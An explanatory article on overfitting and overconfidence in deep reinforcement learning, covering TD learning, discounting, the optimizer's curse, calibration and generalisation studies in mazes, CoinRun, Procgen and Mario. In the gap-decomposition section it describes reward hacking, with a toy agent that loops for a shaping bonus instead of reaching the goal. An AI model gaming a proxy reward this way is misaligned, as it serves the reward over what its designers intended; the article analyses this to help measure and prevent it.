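# Overfitting and overconfidence in deep reinforcement learning under long training and complex rewards

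## How deep reinforcement learning agents are trained, and what overfitting and overconfidence mean for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions rather than being shown the right ones, and a learning rule makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network with many layers, which lets the same methods work on camera images, robot joints or text. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Atari games and Go, to control robots and to tune language models.

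An agent overfits when it does well in the conditions it trained in but worse in other conditions of the same kind. It is overconfident when it predicts more success than it achieves. Long training can cause both problems, and so can a reward made of several weighted terms. The two are easy to confuse because both often show up as an agent that looked good but performs worse than expected in use.

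### A column of five cells

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) works through a toy example with five cells in a column. The agent starts in one of the three inner cells (upper, middle or lower) and moves up or down one cell at a time. The episode ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

The state is the situation the agent faces, here the cell it occupies. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

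G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the upper cell and walks straight down collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. The value of a state is the average return the agent can expect from it, and the Q-value of an action is the average return it can expect after taking that action in that state. The agent has to estimate both.

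One way to do so is the temporal-difference update. After each move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent shifts its estimate V(s) a little:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The step size η sets how far it shifts. The bracket holds the difference between the prediction one move later and the prediction before the move. Q-learning applies the same idea to actions, and assumes that the agent will take the best-looking action next:

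Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In Murphy's run, all the estimates start at 0, with η = 1 and γ = 0.9. During the first episode, the agent wanders until it happens to step from the lower cell to the bottom, and the estimate for that move becomes 1. In the second episode, the move down from the middle cell earns no reward but leads to a cell now worth 1, so its estimate becomes 0.9. In the third, the estimate for the move down from the upper cell becomes 0.81. All three estimates are correct, but only the 1 came from a reward. The 0.9 and the 0.81 were each computed from another estimate, which is called bootstrapping. If the agent had wrongly estimated the last move at 1.5, the error would have spread to the estimates for the moves above it in the same way.

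With a table of six numbers, such errors disappear given enough visits to every cell and a shrinking step size. A neural network has no such guarantee, because an update for one state also changes the output for others. Murphy repeats a classic seven-state example in which every reward is 0, so the true values are all 0 and the approximating function can represent them exactly. Temporal-difference updates still drive the function's weights towards infinity when the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Engineers reduce this instability by computing the target from an older, frozen copy of the network.

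Agents that learn from a replay buffer normally train on data from a different policy. The buffer stores past moves as records of state, action, reward and next state, and the agent trains on random samples from it. The agent uses each record many times, and random sampling separates consecutive moves. The update-to-data ratio is the number of updates per new step in the environment. With a high ratio, the agent learns more from each step but trains repeatedly on the same few records.

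Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the simplest, REINFORCE, the agent plays an episode and then changes the network's weights θ by

η Σ γᵏ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

where π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken at step k, and Gₖ is the return from that step on. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more probable, and the return sets the size of the push. Walking straight down the column raises the probability of "down" in all three inner cells. Stepping from the upper cell to the top returns 0 and so changes nothing, which wastes a useful lesson. The usual repair subtracts a baseline, typically an estimate of the state's value. Against a baseline of 0.4 that step scores −0.4 and becomes less likely. A method that learns such a value estimate by temporal differences alongside the policy is an actor-critic method, and the network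 that produces the estimate is the critic.

On average, "down" scores above the baseline as long as the policy sometimes goes up. The average update toward "down" shrinks as its probability nears 1 but does not reverse, so longer training keeps making the policy more deterministic.

### Training length, episode length and planning horizon

"Long horizon" can refer to training length, episode length or the planning horizon. Training length is the number of environment steps or gradient updates. Episode length is the number of moves before the task ends. The planning horizon is how far ahead rewards still matter to the agent, which the discount factor sets. An agent could train for a million steps in episodes of about three moves, with a planning horizon of ten moves.

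An agent with discount factor γ has a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Murphy interprets discounting by γ as assuming a 1 − γ chance that everything ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 plans as if it had about 100 steps left. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. Rewards lose weight gradually as they get further away, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its full value.

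Overfitting during long training depends mostly on training length, but a long planning horizon can also cause overfitting when data are scarce, even without extra training. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using small random worlds with ten states and two actions. Their agent estimated how the world works from a handful of samples, computed the best policy for that estimated world, and then used the policy in the real one. They always scored the policy with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 but let the agent plan with smaller values, which shorten the horizon. As the planning γ rose, the score in the estimated world kept improving, while the score in the real world improved and then got worse. With more samples, the decline began at a higher γ.

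Jiang and colleagues explain this by counting the policies that could be optimal under some pattern of movement between states, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so there is exactly one such policy, ties aside. As γ rises the set never shrinks, and close to γ = 1 it contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in a world of this size. A larger set makes it more likely that some policy fits chance patterns in the sample. But a low γ makes the agent short-sighted, and the bound they prove on the agent's loss includes both effects. One term, for planning too short, falls as γ approaches the value used for scoring. The other, for the inaccurate model, grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

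Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a related effect in temporal-difference learning, where lowering the discount factor is mathematically the same as keeping the original one and adding a penalty on the square of each value estimate, after some rescaling of the rewards and the step size. If an agent is evaluated with a discount factor of 0.99 but trained with 0.9, the penalty has a weight of 0.05. The penalty holds down high estimates that rest on a few lucky samples. In their grid-world tests, lowering the discount factor helped most when data were few and spread evenly over the states. However, the penalty has little effect on rarely visited states and none on unvisited ones, even though the agent has least reason to trust its value estimates for those states.

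### Why overfitting is hard to see

The standard test for overfitting in an image classifier is to set aside some labelled pictures, train on the rest and compare the error on the two sets. In reinforcement learning it is less clear what to set aside. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent generates its own training data, whose quality depends on what it has already learned. They call train and test splits, and overfitting itself, "either different or non-existent" in this field.

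An agent that settles early on one route mostly gathers data about that route, so its predictions agree well with the data its own behavior produced. Holding back a tenth of the replay buffer would not reveal this overfitting, because the held-back records come from the same behavior.

The other difficulty is that researchers have often tested agents in the same simulator they trained in. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) observe that the only noise in most simulators comes from a random seed, the number that fixes the starting conditions. With a fixed seed and enough training, an agent will encounter all of that noise and can score well by memorising. They therefore use separate seeds for training and testing, and define the generalisation gap as the average return on the training seeds minus the average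 return on 100 unseen ones.

The number of training seeds an agent needed to generalise varied considerably by task. Around ten were enough in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link pendulum upright. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, it did not overfit when given four numbers describing the cart and pole, but clearly overfitted when it had to work from pixels. A simulated arm that threw a ball into a box generalised with five or more seeds. When the arm had to choose among five boxes based on a signal, a generalisation gap remained even with 100 seeds. With only one training seed in the five-box task, performance on unseen seeds improved slightly and then fell as the agent overfitted to that seed, much as game agents memorise whole levels on a larger scale.

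Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an agent can memorise a meaningless reward. They divided the state space into three regions and multiplied the reward in some of them by random numbers between −1 and 1, drawn afresh for each seed. The Cartpole agent learned the scrambled reward when trained on one seed. With 100 seeds it could not, and relied instead on the genuine reward signal unless all three regions were scrambled. More varied training prevented the agent from memorising the scrambled reward, at least in environments this simple.

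A fair test still depends on what may change between training and use. In *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) proposes sorting the research by whether the change is in the observations, the rewards, the way the world responds to actions, or the policy. An agent can cope with new starting positions and fail under a small change in friction, so saying that it generalises means little without specifying the kind of change.

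### Splitting the gap into parts

Take an agent whose critic predicts a high return and which does badly once deployed. The shortfall has more than one possible source, and a simple identity separates them:

own estimate − true performance in deployment
= (own estimate − training reward)
+ (training reward − true objective in training)
+ (true objective in training − true objective in deployment)

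"Training reward" is the return the agent actually earns in its training environments, under the reward it optimises. "True objective" is what the designer wanted, measured in the same environments or in deployment. The intermediate quantities cancel, so the parts always add up. Engineers can use the identity to decide what to measure, though it doesn't explain anything by itself.

If the estimate exceeds the training reward, the agent is overconfident even in the environment it trained in. If the training reward exceeds the true objective, the agent is being rewarded for something the designer did not want. This is called reward hacking, and the reward it exploits is called a proxy reward. If the agent does better on the true objective in training than in deployment, either it has overfitted or the environment has changed more than anyone could expect the agent to handle.

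The column can show each case. Suppose the designer, hoping to speed up learning, adds a second term to the reward: 0.2 for every entry into the middle cell. An agent in the lower cell can now finish for a return of 1, or it can step up, collect 0.2, step back down and repeat. Looping for ever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.05. So the best policy under the new reward never reaches the bottom. The critic may predict this return perfectly, and the agent will loop just as reliably in the next column; the entire gap is reward hacking. The planning horizon matters here as well. At γ = 0.9 the bonus must exceed 0.19 before looping pays, and at γ = 0.99 anything over 0.02 will do. A far-sighted agent can live off very small bonuses. (Murphy describes a safe form of bonus, which pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. Leaving a cell then costs what entering it earned, and the loop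 is worth nothing.)

The overfitting example has no bonus, and a light marks the rewarded end, which may be the top or the bottom. The designer trains the agent on four columns, and by chance (1 in 16) the bottom is rewarded in all of them. The agent learns to go down and ignores the light. In the example of plain overconfidence, the bottom gives a reward only half the time, but the critic still predicts 1 after some lucky early episodes. The table gives the returns from the lower cell.

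| Agent | Own estimate | Training reward | True objective, training | True objective, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops for the bonus | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the light | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trusts early luck | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ignores the light, with a gloomy critic | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows that the total alone can mislead. The critic's pessimism and the overfitting cancel, so the estimate matches deployment exactly, but the agent still fails in half of all columns. Whether an estimate counts as overconfident also depends on where it is used. The second agent's estimate was right in training but is twice as high as it should be in deployment. Overfitting therefore produces overconfidence in new surroundings even when the critic has learned its training surroundings well.

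The four numbers can be compared only if they share a scale, and in practice they often do not. A critic usually predicts a discounted return, while the recorded score is undiscounted. In a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit, a perfectly accurate critic with γ = 0.99 predicts about 0.86 for a route of 15 steps. Next to a recorded score of 1, this looks like an underestimate, but the discount accounts for the whole difference. When the discount is part of the algorithm rather than the task, Patterson and colleagues advise treating it as an internal setting and measuring performance without it. Researchers then need to convert the critic's prediction before comparing it with the score.

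The true objective is harder to express in units of reward, since it may be a count of collisions or a user's satisfaction. All the scores can be rescaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and a competent reference gets 1, but the size of the reward-hacking part then depends on the choice of reference. If no conversion can be justified, reporting the parts separately in their own units is more honest than adding them.

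### Why the best of many estimates is too high

An agent can become overconfident just by choosing the option with the highest estimated value, even when its network and reward are sound. Suppose ten options all have a true value of 0, and the agent estimates each with independent noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the agent will overestimate the option it picks unless all ten estimates are 0 or below, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

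The average size of the error follows from the distribution of the highest draw. The largest of n draws lies below x only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is now the chance that a single normal draw lies below x. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is

∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

with φ the normal density. For n = 10 this comes to about 1.54. The agent expects one and a half standard deviations of value from an option that is worth nothing. For two options the figure is 0.56. The essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 0.85 for three and about 2 for thirty, so the bias climbs quickly at first and then slowly.

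The direction of the error does not depend on the estimates being normally distributed. In every draw, the maximum of several estimates is at least as large as any one of them. Averaged over draws, the maximum is therefore at least as large as the highest true value. The two are equal only if the same option has the highest estimate in every draw.

Ten equal options are the worst case for a given amount of noise. If one option is far better than the rest, the agent will nearly always pick it, and its estimate will have little bias. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 article. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in that article's simulated figures and confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. More data also help, but slowly. Averaging four independent evaluations of each option halves the bias. *A Selection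 Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that, for candidates of equal merit, selection accounts for all of the bias and the first quarter of the observations produces half of it. An early lead in a long comparison is therefore weak evidence that a candidate is better.

Q-learning takes a maximum at every update, so the curse affects it constantly. In an example that Murphy takes from the standard textbook, an agent can end an episode immediately for a reward of 0, or enter a second state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. The agent should end the episode, but if it has tried ten of those actions once each, the best of them will look worth about 1.44 on average, so it enters the second state.

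Bootstrapping then passes the inflated value back to earlier states. If every update adds an error b to the target, the total error e in a task that never ends settles where e = b + γe, so e = b/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that is 100 times b. Korkmaz traces the theory to Thrun and Schwartz, who proved in 1993 that Q-learning fails to find the optimal policy if it overestimates values by γc and γ exceeds 1/(1 + c). At γ = 0.99, a c of just over 0.01 is enough to cause this failure.

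The same arithmetic applies whenever someone keeps the best of several noisy scores. Suppose an engineer saves ten checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different moments in training, tests each and reports the best score. If the checkpoints are equally good and each test score has a standard error of 5 points, the reported score will be about 7.7 points too high on average. The bias is smaller if all ten are tested on the same levels, because some of the luck then affects every score equally and doesn't change which is highest. A team that tries ten weightings of a multi-term reward and publishes the best result introduces the same kind of bias. Training is also a search for a policy that scores well on a limited set of experience, so overfitting can be seen as the optimizer's curse applied to policies. Training for longer and tuning more reward terms both increase the number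 of candidates in the search.

The easiest remedy is to select with one set of data and evaluate with another. Testing the selected checkpoint on fresh data gives an unbiased score, because the luck that helped it get selected does not carry over. Double Q-learning builds the same separation into its update rule. Bayesian methods instead pull extreme estimates towards a prior expectation, so how well they work depends on how good the prior is.

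### Calibration and entropy

Some agents, language models above all, state how likely they are to be right. Such statements are calibrated if they match the frequencies: of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the predictions into bins by stated confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of predictions:

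ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where bin b holds n_b of the N predictions. Say a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it claims 90% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%. On the other 40 it claims 60% and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

This model is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second, and both errors raise its ECE. Average confidence minus overall accuracy, 0.78 − 0.71 = 0.07, shows the direction of the net error, but the two errors partly cancel. A model can also have a low ECE without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 71% of the time and always reports 71% confidence has an ECE of 0. Proper scoring rules address this weakness by rewarding probabilities that are both calibrated and informative.

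Policy entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are in a given state:

H = − Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

With two actions at 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 in natural-log units. It falls to 0.056 at 99% and 1%, and to 0 when one action has all the probability.

A policy can have low entropy without the agent being overconfident, as the column shows. In the original version, "down" is the best move in every inner cell, so a policy that always goes down is optimal and has zero entropy. Murphy notes that every task with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy with no randomness if the agent can see the full state. Now suppose the bottom gives its reward only half the time. "Down" is still best, and a good policy still has zero entropy. The agent is not overconfident if its critic predicts 0.5 from the lower cell, but it is if the critic predicts 0.9, even though the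 policy is the same. An agent with a high-entropy policy can also be overconfident, for example if it picks at random between two levers that each give a reward half the time but expects 0.9 from both.

Overconfidence concerns the results an agent expects from an action, not the probability that it will take that action. The action probability also expresses confidence only when the action is itself a claim. For example, when a language model picks one answer to a multiple-choice question, its probability for that answer is also its confidence that the answer is correct.

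Low entropy during training can also stop an agent from correcting its mistakes. An agent that never tries "up" gathers no evidence about that move, so a wrong estimate for it can persist however long training continues. Engineers often add a small entropy bonus to the objective to keep the agent exploring, but this also gives the agent one more weighted term to optimise.

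## Game agents that memorise their training levels

Video games are convenient for measuring overfitting because a program can generate thousands of levels from the same rules, and researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. The score is usually what the designer wants the agent to maximise, which removes reward hacking from the three-part gap described above. A lower score on new levels than on the training levels is then a sign of overfitting.

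### Mazes with scrambled rewards

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built a maze game for this purpose in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which is separate from the random-seed study above. Each maze holds five objects. Two are worth +1, two are worth −1, and the fifth is a key that is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. An agent loses 0.01 each time it bumps into a wall, and loses 1 point if it has not taken the key after 200 steps. A perfect run scores 2.1. The easiest mazes are empty 9 × 9 rooms, and the hardest are 13 × 13 grids with walls that form tunnels.

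The agents trained with A3C, an actor-critic method in which several copies of the agent play at once and update one shared network. Another copy played only test levels and never sent updates, so the researchers could follow the test score throughout training. Each agent trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, for up to about a billion steps.

The best agents reached the maximum reward on their training levels in every case, but their test rewards varied greatly. Agents trained on only 10 levels did badly on the test levels in all three kinds of maze. Long training lowered the test reward of only a few agents, all with small training sets. For many of the others, especially those trained on more levels, the test reward stayed steady until the end of the run.

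Later work mostly shows the same pattern. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a PPO agent that trained for 30 million steps on a single level and whose test reward stayed low throughout. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. On four simulated robot tasks, PPO's test performance rose early and then became unstable or stopped improving. Extra training often raises the training score but leaves the test score unchanged, which widens the gap between them.

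An agent can earn a high training score either by memorising the levels or by understanding mazes. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of each object's reward in each training level with probability p. The flips stayed the same whenever the agent returned to a level, and the researchers rescaled the rewards so that a perfect run still scored 2.1. At p = 0.5, an object's appearance doesn't indicate whether it is good or bad. The agent can learn which objects to collect only by recognising the level, so a near-perfect training score must come from memory. The test levels kept their ordinary rewards.

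The table gives average rewards in the empty rooms for agents with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Each figure averages the three of 20 runs with the highest training reward, so it leaves out runs that failed to learn.

| Training levels | Training, ordinary rewards | Test, ordinary rewards | Training, random rewards (p = 0.5) | Test, random rewards (p = 0.5) |
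|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The agents memorised 1,000 levels with random rewards almost perfectly. At 10,000 levels they began to run out of capacity, though larger convolutional networks still reached 1.6. With ordinary rewards, the same kind of network generalised almost perfectly from 1,000 levels. An agent that can memorise its training set evidently doesn't necessarily do so when a simpler rule also works.

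The type of network also affected test reward. With 100 ordinary levels, fully connected networks scored 0.9, convolutional networks 1.2 and larger convolutional networks 1.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because an object's value in the ordinary game doesn't depend on its position, and a convolutional filter treats an object the same way wherever it lies. The larger convolutional networks were at least as good at memorising as the fully connected ones, so lower capacity can't explain their better test scores.

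### Why random starts and sticky actions miss it

Researchers who tested Atari agents on their training games knew that the agents might memorise them, and many added randomness to the test. Random starts place the agent somewhere new in the level. With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one, typically with a probability of 0.25. Both methods work well against a program such as Brute, which finds a good sequence of moves and replays it regardless of what is on the screen, because one wrong move can spoil the rest of the sequence.

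Neural networks memorise in a way that tolerates more error. Zhang and colleagues traced the path of an agent trained on 10 tunnel mazes and likened what it had learned to a "soft" lookup table. When a sticky action pushed the agent one cell off its route in a training maze, it corrected itself and collected both good objects. It did so even at a stickiness of 0.99, because a move that suits one cell usually suits the next. In an unseen maze, the same agent took one nearby object and then stayed in its corner until time ran out.

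Sticky actions were nearly useless for detecting memorisation. Agents trained on 10 levels and on 10,000 levels got nearly identical scores on their training levels at every degree of stickiness, even though their test scores differed widely. A harsher version, which repeats the last move the game carried out, made both groups fail equally at high stickiness.

Random starts disturb an agent more than sticky actions do. The agent that coped with sticky actions got trapped when it started from a different cell of the same maze, and finished with a score of −1.34. Random starts can therefore expose an agent that knows only its usual routes, but not one that has memorised the rewards and also learned to navigate. An agent trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards still walked to the right objects from a new starting cell. Average scores in the empty rooms stayed high under random starts even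 for agents trained on 10 levels.

Using the same methods during training raised test rewards a little, but agents in the empty rooms could still fit random rewards almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing on separate levels even when the game is random.

### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark with separate test levels. In their platform game, CoinRun, the agent must run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the episode. A seed determines each level, so the supply is practically unlimited. The researchers trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and also on the unlimited supply, from which an agent saw about two million.

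The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a small three-layer network and by a deeper one known as IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

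The deeper network had no advantage on the test with 100 training levels, but with 4,000 it had almost closed the gap between its training and test scores, while the small network still had a gap of 12 points. The number of levels needed to close the gap also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes where the agent saw only the cells around it, the gap was still about 12 points with 16,000 levels and disappeared only at 128,000.

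Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried the standard remedies from image classification:

- An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, clearly narrowed the gap and worked best at a weight of 10⁻⁴.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped less. Its best rate was 10%.
- Data augmentation, here covering random rectangles of the image with random colours, raised the test score.
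- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages over each batch of data, also gave a significant boost.

Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the L2 penalty was only slightly better than using one of them, so they may all address much the same weakness. Added randomness helped more than any of the four methods. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or raised the entropy bonus, with similar effects. However, these agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as many as those with the L2 penalty, which makes the ranking less certain.

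These findings are compatible with the maze results. Cobbe and colleagues measured whether randomness improved the test score, and it did so slightly in the mazes too. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether randomness stopped agents from memorising, and found that it didn't. An engineer could reasonably add randomness to training to improve test scores without trusting it to detect memorisation.

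### Procgen, then and now

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to 16 games, called Procgen. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also rose with more levels once the set was large enough. They attribute this to the mix of difficulties, because agents learn skills on easy levels that they need for hard ones.

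In another experiment, the researchers imitated the usual Atari set-up by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, and their training curves looked like steady progress. Shuffling the order at test time showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen's standard test uses 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier mode. In August 2026, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still used the easier mode, training agents on the first 200 levels and testing them on later ones. Some studies use the games without measuring generalisation. The main Procgen curves in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) show returns on the 200 training levels. These curves can compare how well methods learn a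 fixed set of levels, but they don't measure performance on new ones.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents with one that presses buttons at random, a comparison most studies omit. In the maze game Heist, PPO agents trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels averaged 6.94 on those levels, against 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels they averaged 3.00, against 3.15 for random play. Finishing a level scores 10 and failing scores 0, so the agents finished about 69% of the training levels but only 30% of the unseen ones, which is no better than random play.

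After 8 million steps, the averages had been 4.42 in training and 2.88 on the test. The longer run added about 2.5 points in training and almost nothing on new levels. It also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training length wasn't the only difference. Keshari's agents were weaker than standard ones in several other games, but in Heist the test curve from 2019 also ended near random play.

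### Repeating the same wrong guess

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain how overfitting can also make an agent overconfident. They turned image labelling into a repeated-guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and picks one of ten labels. A correct guess ends the episode without penalty. A wrong guess loses the agent 1 point, and it must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times.

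In one experiment, a Q-learning agent learned to label pictures from a training set of 10,000. Once the agent has learned a picture's label, always giving that label is perfect play, so training rewards the agent for being fully predictable. On a new picture, the agent either guesses correctly at once or repeats the same mistake until time runs out. It did worse on new pictures than two variants that performed equally well in training. One variant guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried labels in order from most to least likely.

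Suppose the training data justify 60% confidence that a new picture shows a shirt, 30% that it shows a coat and 10% that it shows a pullover. The table gives the average number of wrong guesses under four strategies.

| Strategy | Up to 20 tries | One try only |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 8.0 | 0.40 |
| Work down the list | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Guess at random in proportion to belief | 1.9 | 0.54 |
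| Guess at random in proportion to the square root of belief | 1.7 | 0.60 |

Always guessing the most likely label fails 40% of the time and then loses 20 points, for an average loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. Trying the labels in order of probability loses an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points. With a single try, as in ordinary image classification, guessing the most likely label is the best strategy. Repeating that guess does worse here because the agent has more tries and doesn't use them to test other labels.

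The square root arises because the agent cannot remember its earlier guesses. If it guesses the true label with probability π, it needs 1/π guesses on average. If p is its belief in each label, the expected number of guesses is Σ p/π. Since the π's must add up to 1, this sum is smallest when p/π² is the same for every label, which makes π proportional to √p. Here the best strategy is to guess shirt 47% of the time, coat 33% and pullover 19%.

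The agent sees the whole picture, but many labelling rules fit the training pictures and disagree about new ones. The agent can't tell which rule is right, so the correct label is effectively hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call this situation an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process) is a task in which the agent cannot see everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the limit lies in the agent's knowledge. In this model, each episode starts with a random draw from all the worlds that fit the training data, weighted by how probable they are, and the agent isn't told which one was drawn. They prove that a policy's average return in this model equals its expected return at test time, provided the prior beliefs are right.

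The same thing can happen in a maze, where an agent that always turns left at an unfamiliar junction may walk into the same dead end until the episode is over. An agent that sometimes turns right will eventually get out.

An entropy bonus supplies some of this randomness, but it does so in every state, while a good policy randomises only where the agent is uncertain. For example, suppose an agent faces ten forks in a row, with the goal at either the far left or the far right, and returns to the start after every wrong ending. The best policy without memory picks a direction at random at the first fork and then keeps going the same way, so it succeeds on half of its attempts. If it also strayed 10% of the time at each later fork, it would succeed on about 19%.

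Keshari's results offer some support from real games. In Miner, agents that sampled actions from their learned probabilities averaged 5.93 on unseen levels, compared with 1.17 for random play. The same networks averaged 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. But the cause may differ from the one Ghosh and colleagues describe, because always taking the most probable action also hurt performance on the training levels, where the score was only about 1.2. In another game, Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action gave a better test score than sampling, 25.8 against 22.9.

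### Hedging with four policies

Ghosh and colleagues' remedy, LEEP, trains four policies instead of one, each on its own random resample of the training levels. To act, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives to each action, then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1. During training, a penalty discourages each policy from differing much from this combination.

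If the rule combines two policies that both give "left" a probability of 0.95, the combined policy does too. If one gives left 0.9 and the other gives right 0.8, the combined policy goes left 53% of the time and right 47%. The combined policy is more random where its members disagree, and disagreement is a rough sign that the training levels don't determine the best action.

With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. The difference was clearest in Maze with only 50 levels, where PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP's did not decline. Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Averaging the policies instead of taking the maximum also did worse than LEEP.

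Four resamples only crudely represent what the agent doesn't know, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. All four policies could share a mistake, in which case they would agree and the combined policy would make it too. LEEP's agents also don't remember failed attempts, so they can't rule out what has failed and try the remaining options in turn.

### Whether more levels are enough

All of this may be a problem of too little training data, which generating more levels would solve. The evidence for this is strong. With more levels, the gap between training and test performance almost disappeared in the grid mazes, in CoinRun and in many Procgen games, and the Cartpole agents of Zhang and colleagues stopped memorising scrambled rewards once they had 100 seeds. When a generator is available and covers the situations the agent will meet, more levels should probably be the first thing to try.

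Generating levels takes almost no compute, but training on them takes a lot. A 200-million-step Procgen run took about 24 GPU-hours in 2019, so three runs of each game would take about 1,150 GPU-hours. On a harder version of CoinRun with an unlimited supply of levels, training took about 6 billion steps to converge. PPO can also stop improving long before it has mastered a varied game. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026), running more than a million copies of the environment at once overcame such a plateau, and performance kept rising up to a trillion steps, 5,000 times the length of a Procgen run.

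Training on more levels can make agents perform worse if the step budget doesn't also increase. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents to play Super Mario Bros. on 100 to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. All the agents earned rewards for progress and for winning. The "killer" also earned a bonus for defeating enemies, and the "collector" earned one for picking up coins and power-ups. The table shows the percentage of test levels won in at least one of ten attempts, which is a generous measure.

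| Training levels | Runner (no bonus) | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so an agent with 50,000 levels played each level a fifth as often as one with 10,000. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies is riskier than running or collecting and may take more practice, which could explain the killer's drop. The collector had the most reward terms and the best final result, so adding terms to a reward doesn't always make an agent generalise worse.

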